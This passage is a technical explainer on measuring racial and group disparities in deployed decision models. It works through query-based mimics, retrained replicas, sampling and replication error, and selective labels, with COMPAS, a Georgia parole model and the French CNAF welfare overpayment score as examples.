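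The two reconstructions disagree about the youngest defendants. Tan and colleagues' mimic gave 18- and 19-year-olds low risk, whereas in Rudin and colleagues' version age adds most to the scores of the youngest. Both could be right, because the mimic describes how scores vary among people who look alike in ProPublica's file, while Rudin and colleagues were trying to isolate the part of the formula that uses age.

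They also examined whether the score depends on race. After subtracting the age effect, they trained four types of model to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as a feature. Including race improved the predictions slightly each time. For boosted decision trees, the error fell from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account, and that ProPublica's regression was unsound because it assumed a linear effect of age. (ProPublica in fact sorted defendants into three age bands, which is crude but not linear.) Similar accuracy with and without race is limited evidence, however, because a formula that ignores race could fit the data even if COMPAS uses race.

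None of this changes the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found, which doesn't depend on how COMPAS works, but it does affect what might explain the gap. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A difference in age between Black and White defendants could therefore produce such a gap even in a model that doesn't use race.

### When learning the model saves queries

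An auditor with query access could estimate the gap in flagging rates by submitting the records of randomly chosen people. Alternatively, the auditor could use the queries to train a mimic, then calculate the gap from the mimic's predictions for a large population. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) compares the number of queries each approach needs, assuming that the auditor knows what class of model the organisation uses and has unlimited records without the model's predictions.

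With random sampling, the number of queries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept in the statistical parity difference. The earlier sample-size table is based on this rule, which holds for any model.

Learning a simple model can take far fewer queries. A linear classifier splits people into two classes with a flat boundary. An auditor who already knows roughly where the boundary lies can query only the people close to it. A few more queries then greatly improve precision, as in a guessing game where each answer halves the range. For some linear classifiers with d inputs and well-behaved populations, the number of queries grows only with d·log(1/ε).

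| Inputs (d) | Accepted error (ε) | Random sampling: 1/ε² | Learning first: d·log(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 400 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 400 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 4,600 |

These figures use natural logarithms and leave out constant factors, so they show how the number of queries grows, not how many a real audit would need. Learning requires far fewer queries with 10 inputs, but with 1,000 inputs it requires fewer only if the auditor needs high precision.

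The advantage disappears for complex models. Yan and Zhang measure complexity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible combination. They prove that when this number is much larger than 1/ε², no method can do substantially better than random sampling in the worst case, because answers about some people then reveal little about the rest. The proof uses a population and model chosen to be difficult, so a real complex model may be easier to audit than this worst case.

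The mimic also has to be very accurate. Let α be the disagreement rate, the share of people to whom the mimic and the deployed model give different decisions, and let p be the smaller group's share of the population. Yan and Zhang prove that

error in the disparity ≤ α/p

The surrogate's error in estimating the disparity is largest when all its disagreements with the deployed model fall in the smaller group and go in the same direction. If that group makes up 10 percent of the population, a surrogate that agrees with the deployed model 99 percent of the time could still be wrong about the disparity by 0.10. To guarantee an error of at most 0.02, it would have to agree at least 99.8 percent of the time. Disagreements often cancel out in practice, but an auditor can't rely on that without checking.

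### More than two groups

With more than two groups, the auditor may want the largest gap between any two of them. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) says that reconstructing the model usually takes about d/ε² queries, where d measures the complexity of the model's class. Direct estimation takes about k/ε² queries for k groups. By these figures, direct estimation needs fewer queries whenever k is less than d. The figure for reconstruction is higher than in the table above because it covers models in general and doesn't assume the favourable conditions that let an auditor locate a linear boundary with few queries.

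In a third approach, proposed by Ajarra and Basu, the auditor submits one person from each group, and the organisation returns only the differences between the model's decisions. For a Black and a White prisoner, the answer is 0 if the model treated both alike, and +1 or −1 if it flagged only one of them. The auditor starts with a set of candidate rules for these comparisons, queries only combinations of people on which the remaining candidates disagree, and discards the candidates that don't match the organisation's answer.

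For some audits, learning these comparisons is provably strictly easier than reconstructing the model. Even a linear classifier with two inputs can be hard to reconstruct in the worst case, because two candidates may differ on a single case and the auditor can tell them apart only by querying that case. Comparisons can remove this difficulty. For a fixed class of comparison rules, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, instead of 1/ε². The guarantee requires the true rule to be among the auditor's candidates.

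In tests on models trained with three standard datasets, including COMPAS, the method generally had much smaller errors after 1,000 queries than reconstruction or direct estimation. The exception was when reconstruction identified the exact model from a finite list of candidates, which brought its error close to zero, but auditors seldom have such a list. In a two-group test on COMPAS data with linear models, the new method and Yan and Zhang's both had errors below 0.0001, so choosing between them would make no practical difference there.

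The organisation must run its model once per group for each comparison, so 1,000 comparisons between two groups take 2,000 predictions. The main practical benefit may be confidentiality, because the auditor never sees an individual decision. This makes the model harder to copy and might make a reluctant organisation more willing to cooperate.

### Auditing language models with fewer queries

Language models are far more complex than the classifiers in most of this theory, and outsiders often pay for each query. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a surrogate could still help. They audited two systems, each with a pool of about 50,000 texts. One was a hate-speech classifier that they had biased by flipping some of its training labels. The other was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, which they asked to infer people's occupations from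 short biographies.

The disparity metric is the difference in AUC between the groups. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a hateful comment, than to a randomly chosen negative one. The disparity was about 0.14 for the biased classifier and between 0.02 and 0.045 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Hartmann and colleagues first trained a mimic of the hate-speech classifier using BERT, a much smaller language model than today's chatbots. After a few hundred queries, the mimic's scores closely matched the classifier's, but its disparity between groups came close to the true value only after roughly 500 to 750 queries. Before then, the size of the disparity was often wrong even when its direction was right. As Yan and Zhang's bound suggests, a mimic can be accurate for most texts and still make errors that affect the comparison between groups.

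The researchers looked for the range of disparities consistent with the answers received so far, because waiting for an accurate mimic would have used up much of the query budget. In each round, they trained one BERT model to have the largest possible disparity and another to have the smallest, with both required to match every score already received to within 0.01. The true disparity should lie between those of the two models, and the midpoint serves as the estimate. They then queried the 16 texts on which the two models disagreed most and repeated the process.

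The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below 0.02. Stratified sampling chooses texts at random while keeping the mix of groups and labels representative.

| Method | Hate speech | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 1,748 |
| Upper and lower bounds, texts chosen by stratified sampling | 457 | 512 |
| Upper and lower bounds, texts chosen by disagreement | 144 | 340 |

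Most of the reduction in queries came from the bounds, and choosing the texts carefully reduced the number further. The full method's advantage was smaller when a larger error was acceptable. For an error of 0.05 on the occupations task, it needed 148 queries, while stratified sampling needed 212. The full method was less accurate than sampling for about the first 100 queries on that task.

An auditor could not stop as early as these figures imply, because an auditor sees only the interval, while Hartmann and colleagues knew the true disparity and could see when the error had become small. In their tuning runs, the version that chose texts by disagreement ended with average intervals 0.16 to 0.18 wide, even where its estimates were off by only about 0.025. The interval contained the true value more than 95 percent of the time for hate speech, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs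 much more from BERT. The researchers advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the two models differ this much.

The method also uses more computation to reduce the number of queries. Each run took about four to six hours on a graphics processor, or 17 to 40 seconds per query. That may be worthwhile if the organisation limits queries or charges heavily for them. Otherwise, random sampling is simpler, needs no assumptions about the model, and has a margin of error that the auditor can calculate in advance.

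## Building a replica when no predictions are available

An auditor who has outcomes but none of the deployed model's predictions must train a replica instead of a mimic. In the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, the auditor knows the deployed model's class and settings, and has records from the same dataset that the organisation used for training. These conditions are favourable, since real auditors often have to guess some of this information.

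### The procedure

1. Establish how the organisation built its model. The auditor needs to know the model class, the settings, the features, the exact definition of the outcome, the period that the training data cover, and the threshold.
2. Divide the audit data into training rows and measurement rows. A model usually fits its own training rows better than new ones, so the auditor shouldn't measure disparities on them.
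3. Train the replica on the training rows, using the recorded outcome as the label.
4. Score the measurement rows with the replica and apply the threshold to turn the scores into decisions.
5. Compute the parity metric and its interval from those decisions.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step. A score used by CNAF, France's national family allowance fund, shows what can go wrong when an auditor guesses. The fund pays benefits to 13.8 million households a month and scores each on how likely it is to have been overpaid. Inspectors use the score to choose which files to check. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains how the fund built the latest version.

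The score predicts overpayments that total at least €600 and last at least six months. In a random sample of 12,000 files, 18 percent had such an overpayment. An auditor who had followed the public debate might assume that the score predicts fraud, which is much rarer. Only 7 percent of the checks that the score prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. People who hide income may differ from people who misunderstand a form, so a replica trained on fraud could flag different households.

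The previous version was in use from late 2019 until January 2026, but CNAF had built it from records covering October 2015 to March 2017, so it did not reflect later reforms to in-work and housing benefits. A replica trained on records from 2023 would have reflected different benefit rules.

For the new version, CNAF ruled out using the claimant's sex, address and nationality as features, along with behavioural data such as how often someone logs in to the fund's website. If the auditor's file has a column for sex and the replica uses it, the replica may treat men and women with otherwise identical files differently, which the deployed model can't do. The replica will also make errors if it leaves out a feature that the deployed model uses.

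**The model class and settings.** CNAF uses two logistic regressions, each of which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. One covers the months before the state began pre-filling claimants' income declarations, and the other covers the months since. A household's score is the average of the two, weighted by how many of the past 24 months fall in each period. In most of France the change came in March 2025, so the newer model had a weight of about 10/24 in January 2026 and will determine the whole score from March 2027. A replica made of a single logistic regression would therefore have the wrong structure, even though its model class is correct.

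Zaccour and colleagues repeated their simulations with four model classes and found that the choice made no difference to their results. However, their auditor always knew which class the organisation had used, so the simulations did not test the effect of guessing the wrong class.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal for CNAF's model because inspectors see files ranked by score and work from the top. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing, quotes minutes from the fund's ethics committee stating that inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1 percent and far fewer below that. According to the minutes, published by CNAF (2025), single-parent families accounted for 27 percent of the long, large overpayments but 49 percent of the top 1 percent of scores under the model's previous version. A replica with a threshold of 0.5 would measure the disparity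 in a different part of the ranking.

An auditor who doesn't know the threshold may know what share of people the organisation flags, and can then set the replica's threshold to flag the same share. In the parole example, the board's model flagged 206 of 400 people, or 51.5 percent. The auditor can also compare the replica's accuracy with any figure the organisation has published. A large mismatch means some part of the reconstruction is wrong, but a close match is weaker evidence that the reconstruction is right, because very different models can have the same accuracy.

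### Copying a formula instead of retraining

If an organisation releases its model's weights, the auditor can write them into a program and obtain the deployed model's output for any complete record. This re-implementation requires no outcomes or training and gives the auditor something close to query access. Retraining produces new weights, which may differ from the originals even if the auditor follows the organisation's method exactly.

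Two well-known audits by outsiders are closer to re-implementation than to retraining. In one of them, published in 2016, Lum and Isaac could run PredPol on police records because its developers had published the algorithm in an academic journal. Zaccour and colleagues group this study with audits that had query access, which reasonably describes what the published algorithm provided.

They describe La Quadrature du Net's 2023 audit of the CNAF score as a replication by auditors who knew only the objective function. But according to the group's own account, *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*, it obtained the source code of two earlier versions, used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018, including the variables' weights. CNAF first sent code with almost all the variable names blacked out, and revealed more of them only after France's commission on access to administrative documents intervened.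 Six variables remained hidden in the older version and three in the newer one. CNAF refused to release the version then in use.

The group had the formula but no data on real claimants, so it invented five households, each with two children. It filled in about thirty variables for each household and varied only those related to work, income, benefits, marital status and disability. The well-off family's score was close to zero. Families on the minimum income benefit scored much higher, as did a family with a disabled parent who worked.

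The weights in these calculations came from CNAF, not from retraining. The scores were uncertain because some variables were hidden and because each household was based on assumptions, and La Quadrature du Net presented them as indicative only. Five invented households also can't provide a parity metric, which would require knowing how many real households resemble each one.

The dispute has since moved to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, where 15 organisations challenged the score in October 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reported in January 2026 that ten more had joined and the claimants expected a hearing in the spring. On 15 January, CNAF published the code and weights of its new version. In February the claimants were still waiting for the code of the previous version, which was in use when they brought the case.

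An outsider would need a replica only for that previous version, and training one would require claimants' records from 2015 to 2017. The claimants obtained better evidence, an internal CNAF study that used the deployed model's own scores for all claimants in 2024 to compare the top 5 percent with everyone else. The study found that people on several benefits, including the minimum income benefit, were overrepresented in the top 5 percent under both the previous version and the new one.

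CNAF has told the court that its own study is not reliable or significant. La Quadrature du Net replies that the study covers every claimant, so sampling cannot have biased it. The group also calculates that checks prompted by the score reached about 1.9 percent of households in 2021, nearly all of which would fall within the top 5 percent of scores. A gap in the top 5 percent could shrink among the households that inspectors check, but it doesn't seem to for single-parent families, who make up 49 percent of the top 1 percent.

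The claimants also make an argument that depends on having the weights. They say that the score discriminates directly if it uses a legally protected characteristic with an odds ratio above 1, meaning that the characteristic raises the odds of a high-risk prediction. CNAF answers that it needs these characteristics to calculate people's benefits. A replica could not settle the factual part of this argument, because its odds ratios might differ from CNAF's.

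### Sampling error and replication error

When an auditor measures a disparity on a replica, two errors separate the result from the figure the auditor wants:

replica's measured disparity − deployed model's true disparity
= (replica's measured disparity − replica's true disparity) + (replica's true disparity − deployed model's true disparity)

Here "true" means measured on the whole population. The first bracket is the sampling error and the second is the replication error. The number of measurement rows appears only in the first.

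Suppose the board's model has a true statistical parity difference (SPD) of −0.17 and the replica has one of −0.13, so the replication error is 0.04. If the groups are the same size and both models flag about 70 percent of people, the auditor can expect intervals like these:

| Measurement rows | Typical interval from the replica | Contains −0.17? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | −0.18 to −0.08 | Yes |
| 8,100 | −0.15 to −0.11 | No |
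| 130,000 | −0.135 to −0.125 | No |

All three intervals are correct for the replica. As the number of rows grows, the auditor becomes more certain of a figure that is wrong for the board's model. The interval's formula has no term for replication error, so the auditor can't detect the problem from the interval.

Training the replica on more people can reduce replication error somewhat, because a replica trained on few people picks up accidental patterns in their records. But the board's model was also trained on a limited set of people and picked up its own accidental patterns, which even a replica trained on unlimited data would not reproduce. More data also can't correct a wrong guess about the features or the outcome.

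### How large can the replication error be?

The size of the error depends on how often the two models disagree and in which direction. Take one group of people. Let u be the share whom the deployed model clears and the replica flags, and let v be the share whom the replica clears and the deployed model flags. Everyone else gets the same decision from both, so

deployed model's clearance rate − replica's clearance rate = u − v
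disagreement rate d = u + v

Since u and v can't be negative, u − v must lie between −d and +d. The SPD is the clearance rate for Black prisoners minus the rate for White prisoners. Subtracting the replica's SPD from the deployed model's therefore gives

SPD(deployed) − SPD(replica) = (u_B − v_B) − (u_W − v_W)

and so

|SPD(deployed) − SPD(replica)| ≤ d_B + d_W

The two SPDs can differ by at most the sum of the disagreement rates in the two groups. Yan and Zhang's bound, which divides the overall disagreement rate by the smaller group's share of the population, follows from this one. The same reasoning works for the equal opportunity difference if the auditor counts disagreements only among people with no new arrest.

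Suppose the models disagree about 10 percent of each group. If the replica clears an extra 10 percent of Black prisoners and flags an extra 10 percent of White prisoners, the SPDs differ by 0.20. If it clears an extra 10 percent of both groups, the SPDs are equal. They are also equal if, within each group, the replica clears an extra 5 percent and flags a different 5 percent.

An auditor without predictions can't measure the disagreement rate, but can sometimes use the models' accuracy to find an upper bound. In a yes-or-no decision, two models disagree about a person only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If both models are 99 percent accurate in each group, they disagree about at most 2 percent of the people in each group, and their SPDs differ by no more than 0.04.

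In that case, the auditor hardly needs a replica. If the model is wrong about 1 percent of each group, the share it clears in each group is within 1 percentage point of the share who had no new arrest, so the recorded outcomes alone give its SPD to within 0.02. Replicas would be most useful when the outcome is hard to predict, but that is also when accuracy guarantees least about how closely a replica matches the model.

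### Why equally accurate models differ

The parole model in Zaccour and colleagues' simulations was right about 68 percent of people. Two models with that accuracy would disagree about 64 percent of people if they were never wrong about the same person, and about 2 × 0.68 × 0.32, or 44 percent, if their errors were unrelated. Models with the same features and training method usually share many errors and disagree less often, but equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Even matching the number of errors of each kind would help little. Given the error rates that Zaccour and colleagues report, two models with identical confusion matrices could still disagree about roughly 59 percent of people.

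In the Georgia data, 58 percent of the people released were arrested again, so flagging everyone would have been correct 58 percent of the time. The model's accuracy was only 10 percentage points higher. When the features predict the outcome this weakly, many people have scores near the threshold, and small changes in the model can reverse the decisions about them.

These reversals can change the disparity without changing the accuracy. The table compares the board's model with two imaginary replicas on the 400 people in the parole example. All three make the same predictions for the White prisoners and are right about 140 of the 200 Black prisoners.

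| | Board's model | Replica 1 | Replica 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest, cleared (of 100) | 60 | 75 | 45 |
| Black, new arrest, flagged (of 100) | 80 | 65 | 95 |
| Black prisoners judged correctly | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Share of Black prisoners cleared | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| SPD | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.32 |

An auditor who checked accuracy in each group would find that both replicas match the deployed model exactly. Yet the auditor would estimate near parity between the groups from one replica and a gap almost twice the true size from the other.

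Model multiplicity makes such differences possible however carefully the auditor follows the organisation's method. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) examine the "Rashomon set", every model whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. They count each way of assigning decisions to N people as a separate model, which gives 2^N possible models. Many of these would not come from any ordinary training method, so an auditor who retrains a model should expect a narrower range of disparities than the full Rashomon set contains.

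Dai and colleagues found that choosing a model from the set on accuracy alone gives a much less fair model than searching for the fairest one. An ordinary replica is chosen on accuracy alone, so it may exaggerate the disparity if the organisation searched for a less discriminatory model before deployment, as some US financial institutions do. It may understate the disparity if the organisation made choices that increased it.

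*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one such search, the US National Fair Housing Alliance adjusted the training of mortgage models and reduced racial disparities in loan approvals by 13 percent without making the system less accurate. If that figure is relative to the original gap, a disparity of 0.10 would fall to 0.087. A change this small would be within the sampling error of most audits, so multiplicity doesn't always make a replica badly wrong. The paper also argues that lenders should compare different families of models, since these can perform similarly but differ in fairness.

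Chance during training also causes variation. A neural network starts from random weights and processes the training rows in a random order. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026) note in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* that Ganesh and colleagues retrained networks in 2023 to separate the effects of these two steps on group fairness. A standard logistic regression trained twice on the same rows gives the same weights, so an auditor of a model like CNAF's can ignore this randomness. A different sample of training rows would still change the weights.

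### Training many replicas

How much the disparity varies depends on the data and the type of model, so a spread measured in one study may not apply to another audit. The auditor can measure it directly by training many replicas:

1. Set aside one group of measurement rows and keep it the same throughout.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the training rows, choose a new random seed, and train a replica. Repeat this a few hundred times.
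3. If some part of the organisation's method is unknown, vary it across plausible values. For example, the auditor might train some replicas with shallow decision trees and others with deep ones.
4. Discard replicas that conflict with known facts about the deployed model, such as its accuracy or the share of people it flags.
5. Compute the metric for each remaining replica and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent.

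Because every replica uses the same measurement rows, this range shows only how much the models differ. To include sampling error, the auditor can resample the measurement rows for each replica. Reporting the results separately for each plausible value is also useful. If shallow trees give an SPD of about −0.15 and deep trees give one of about −0.05, the result depends mainly on tree depth, which the board could disclose.

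Suppose 200 replicas give a range from −0.21 to −0.05. The auditor can say that models built this way, from similar data, tend to flag Black prisoners more often than White ones. This finding about the training recipe would describe the board's model only if that model were a typical product of the same recipe, in which case the range would contain its disparity roughly 95 percent of the time. The auditor can't test whether the model is typical without its predictions, and it could be atypical for ordinary reasons. The board might have tried fifty models and chosen the one it liked best, or a developer might have adjusted some weights by hand.

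Rudoler and colleagues similarly distinguish the fairness of one fitted model from "data fairness", which concerns the process that generated the data. For the parole data, let D(x) be the true chance of a new arrest for people with features x. Their main measure, which does not involve any particular model, is the average of D(x) among Black prisoners minus the average among White prisoners.

They also propose a way to estimate this gap without hundreds of replicas. The auditor trains one model to predict arrest and another to predict a person's group from the features, then takes the average predicted risk for each group on separate rows. Next, the auditor corrects each average for the arrest model's errors, giving more weight to errors on people whose features are typical of that group. In simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true gap more often than intervals based on a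 single fitted model and produced fewer false findings of unfairness in the population.

An auditor sometimes wants this kind of estimate. If the board retrains its model every few months, an audit of the current version will soon be out of date, and it may be more useful to know what the recipe tends to produce. But an auditor who has the deployed model's predictions and wants to know about that model should leave out variation between replicas. Rudoler and colleagues cite a study of insurance pricing in which Huang and Hooker found that using the wrong kind of uncertainty for a fixed model can make intervals too wide and hide discrimination.

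### When the model has shaped the outcomes

Training many replicas doesn't help if the recorded outcomes are misleading, because every replica will learn from the same records. The records can be misleading when the deployed model has influenced which outcomes were recorded, a problem known as selective labels. The parole board learns whether people are arrested again only if it releases them, and it bases those releases partly on the model's predictions.

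Suppose that 60 percent of prisoners under 21 with several earlier convictions would be arrested again if the board released them all. The board's model learned this from older records and flags the whole group. After interviewing them, the board releases only the 30 in every 100 who seem most settled, and 9 of those 30 are arrested again. A replica trained on the released prisoners will estimate the group's risk at 30 percent and, with a threshold of 50 percent, will clear everyone in it.

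If these young prisoners make up 20 percent of the Black prisoners and 5 percent of the White prisoners whom the board considers, the replica will clear that much more of each group. Its SPD will be 0.15 higher than that of the board's model, so a true gap of −0.17 would appear as −0.02. The replica may have the right class, settings and features, and may predict arrests well among people like those released, but it has learned a different target from the board's model.

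Welfare records can distort a replica in the opposite way. An overpayment usually stays hidden until someone checks the file, and inspectors concentrate on files with high scores. If an auditor treats every unchecked household as having no overpayment, the "overpaid" label will appear mostly among households that the deployed model ranked highly, and the replica will partly reproduce that ranking. The replica will be closer to the deployed model than it should be, but the auditor will misread its errors, because some households it appears to flag wrongly will have overpayments that nobody looked for. Using only the checked files avoids the false labels but leaves an unrepresentative set of households.

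Police records have a similar weakness, because officers record more crime in the places they patrol. A replica trained on these records learns where police found crime, which may differ from where crime occurred.

CNAF avoids much of this problem in its own training data. Every year it checks 6,000 files chosen at random, whatever their scores, and it trained the new version of its model on the checks for 2022 and 2023. About 2,160 of those 12,000 files had a large, prolonged overpayment. CNAF also keeps the model fixed for several years instead of updating it with the results of each check, so its selections don't feed back into its training. An outsider could train a replica on the same target as CNAF with the randomly checked files, but not with only the results of checks prompted by the score.

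A parole board is unlikely to release prisoners at random for an audit. The auditor can instead look for outcomes from before the board adopted the model, which the model can't have influenced. But those records also have a selection problem, since the board chose whom to release then too.

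## Splitting the data, and reliability at equal sample sizes

An auditor with a replica can measure the disparity only on the rows not used for training, while an auditor with the deployed model's predictions can use every row. Zaccour and colleagues simulated both kinds of audit to compare their reliability.

### How the simulations worked

They used two public datasets. The first covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015 (14,847 Black and 10,988 White). The second comes from the American Community Survey and covers 221,702 low-income people in New York State between 2015 and 2018 (45,515 Black or Native American and 176,187 White). The New York model predicts who has public health insurance, so an agency can direct help to people without it.

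Each simulated audit had the same steps:

1. Split the dataset at random. The organisation gets 70 percent of the rows for training, and the auditor gets the other 30 percent.
2. Train the organisation's model. The main results use XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
3. For an audit with predictions, compute the parity metric on the audit data and bootstrap it 500 times.
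4. For an audit with a replica, split the audit data again, train the replica on 70 percent of them, and compute the metric on the other 30 percent.

Zaccour and colleagues repeated this over 100 random splits. For each metric, they computed a 95 percent interval from the estimates based on the deployed model's predictions for the full audit data, and treated this baseline interval as a stand-in for the truth. They then gave the auditor fewer rows and recorded the overlap share, the proportion of the new estimates that fell inside the baseline interval.

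The full audit data had 7,751 rows for the parole model and 66,525 for the New York model. The overlap share measures precision relative to each model's full data, so audits with equal shares can have different margins of error. With 3 percent of the rows, both audits had overlap shares of about 0.2. But by the standard-error formula, the margin for the statistical parity difference (SPD) would be about ±0.12 for the 233 parole rows and ±0.05 for the 1,996 New York rows. The New York audit could still detect a gap of 0.10.

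Both models had fairly small racial disparities. To test larger ones, Zaccour and colleagues changed the group labels, assigning 95 percent of the people with a positive prediction to the underprivileged group and "the rest" to the privileged group. The parole model's reported error rates imply that it flags about 704 of every 1,000 people, so this would label 669 of them Black and 35 White. If the 296 people it doesn't flag keep their recorded race, it flags about 81 percent of the Black group and 20 percent of the White group, a gap of about 0.6. If "the rest" also includes those 296 people, the gap is about 0.9.

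### Results with equal numbers of measurement rows

The table shows overlap shares averaged across both datasets, both levels of disparity and three metrics. The 20 percent figure for audits with predictions uses only the main metric for each dataset. The last column shows the share that sampling error alone would produce, calculated with the formula explained below.

| Share of the audit data used for measurement | Parole rows | With predictions | With a replica | Sampling error alone |
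|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 233 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 1,550 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 2,325 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 6,201 | 0.90 | – | 0.92 |

The last replica cell is empty because training had used up 70 percent of the audit data. In the other rows, the two kinds of audit were almost equally reliable.

"Equal sample size" here means an equal number of measurement rows. The replica measured on 2,325 parole rows had also used 5,426 rows for training. An auditor with predictions could have measured on all 7,751 rows, so with equal total data, the audit from predictions is clearly more precise.

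The auditor knew the model class and settings and drew on the same dataset, so the replica differed from the deployed model only in being trained on data from different and fewer people (5,426 instead of about 18,000).

The results for small samples may further overstate how well the replica performs. Zaccour and colleagues do not specify whether they retrained it each time they reduced the sample. An auditor who has 233 rows for measurement after a 70/30 split has only about 540 for training. If the simulated replica was trained on all 5,426 rows, it was better than the one this auditor could build.

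### What sampling error alone predicts

If a replica behaved exactly like the deployed model, only sampling error would push its estimates outside the baseline interval. That interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the true disparity. An estimate that uses only a fraction f of the rows has a standard error 1/√f times as large. Measured in these larger standard errors, the baseline interval extends only 1.96√f either side. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, then

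overlap share = 2Φ(1.96√f) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For f = 0.3, 1.96√f is 1.07 and Φ is 0.858, so the overlap share is 0.72. With all the rows, the formula gives 0.95. Zaccour and colleagues put the overlap at full size at 100 percent, but a 95 percent interval leaves out a twentieth of the estimates that define it.

The formula doesn't depend on the metric, the group sizes or the size of the disparity, which would explain why the results are so uniform. With 30 percent of the rows, the replica's overlap share was between 0.65 and 0.70 in all 12 combinations of dataset, disparity level and metric.

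Both kinds of audit give overlap shares slightly below the formula's predictions, probably because the simulations resample twice. Drawing a subsample of m rows gives an estimate with a variance of about s²/m, where s² is the variance contributed by a single row. Bootstrapping that subsample adds roughly the same variance again. The baseline's variance also increases, but slightly less, because each audit set contains 30 percent of the whole dataset and so can't differ from it as much. To account for both effects, we can replace f in the formula with 1.7f/(2 − 0.3f). The predicted overlap shares for the four lines of the table then become 0.25, 0.59, 0.69 and 0.92, which are closer to the results. This explanation is an inference, because Zaccour and colleagues say that their intervals come from both bootstrapping and repeated splits, but not exactly how they combined the two.

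If replication error had been large, the replica's overlap shares should have fallen well below those of the audits with predictions, and they did not. In the low-disparity parole case, for example, the overlap share for SPD with 30 percent of the rows was 0.72 with predictions and 0.70 with a replica. If replication error caused this whole difference, its standard deviation would be about 0.006, compared with a standard error of about 0.019 from sampling 2,325 rows.

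The design could hide replication error because the baseline interval combines 100 splits, each with a different deployed model. A replica can therefore fall inside the interval without matching the model it was meant to copy. However, if the disparities of those models had varied much, the interval would have been wider, and even estimates from small samples would have fallen inside it more often than the formula predicts. They fell inside less often than predicted, so the models probably had similar disparities.

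### The high-disparity cases

The high-disparity results are weaker evidence about replicas. In real data, a model treats groups differently because their features differ or because it uses the group label, whereas in these simulations the predictions determine the group labels. This hardly matters to an auditor who has the deployed model's predictions, since the metric is still a difference between two proportions.

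Zaccour and colleagues do not specify which model's predictions determined the labels, which matters when the audit uses a replica. If the deployed model's predictions did, any disagreement between the two models would shrink the measured gap. For example, if a replica reversed 5 percent of the deployed model's positive decisions and 5 percent of its negative ones, a gap of 0.61 would fall to 0.55. The baseline interval extends only about 0.02 on either side, so almost all of the replica's estimates would fall outside it.

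The replicas overlapped with the baseline about as often in the high-disparity cases as in the others, so each replica's own predictions more likely determined the labels. If so, a replica would have the large disparity regardless of what it had learned. Such a test can't show whether a replica would reproduce a large disparity in real data.

The low-disparity cases are better evidence, and they lead to much the same conclusion. With 30 percent of the rows, their overlap share averaged 0.71 using predictions and 0.68 using a replica.

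### Why replication added so little error

A likely reason is that the disagreements between the models mostly cancelled out. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, found a similar pattern on the COMPAS data. They drew 101 bootstrap samples of the training rows, trained a random forest on each, and compared the forests' decisions about the same people. For about half of the people, two randomly chosen forests would agree less than 70 percent of the time. For nearly a quarter, the forests split almost evenly between the two decisions. Yet the average gaps in error rates between the two racial groups were fairly small, and decisions about both groups were almost equally inconsistent.

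The cancellation is not guaranteed. On an older census dataset used to predict income, Cooper and colleagues found that decisions about men were less consistent than decisions about women. They also found that individual models could have "radically different group-specific error rates" on tasks where the average model came close to parity. An auditor who trains only one replica could therefore find a much larger disparity than the average model has.

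Neural networks may be even less predictable. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reports that the average odds difference varied widely between training runs of the same network, and even between successive passes through the data within one run. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed relatively stable. The small replication error in Zaccour and colleagues' simulations, which used XGBoost and similar methods on two tabular datasets, may therefore not carry over to other models.

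### What the split costs

In these simulations, the replica's main disadvantage came from having fewer measurement rows. The table shows the effect of having fewer rows for the 7,751 parole rows, assuming the model flags about 70 percent of each group.

| Training/measurement split | Training rows | Measurement rows | Margin of error for SPD | Total data needed to match ±0.021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
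| No replica (predictions available) | 0 | 7,751 | ±0.021 | – |
| 30/70 | 2,325 | 5,426 | ±0.025 | 1.4 times |
| 50/50 | 3,876 | 3,875 | ±0.029 | 2 times |
| 70/30 | 5,426 | 2,325 | ±0.038 | 3.3 times |

With a 70/30 split, the auditor would need about 25,800 rows, as many as in the entire Georgia dataset, to match the precision of an audit with predictions. When data are plentiful, the split widens the margin of error less in absolute terms. For the New York model, the margin would grow from about ±0.009 to ±0.016, which few auditors would notice.

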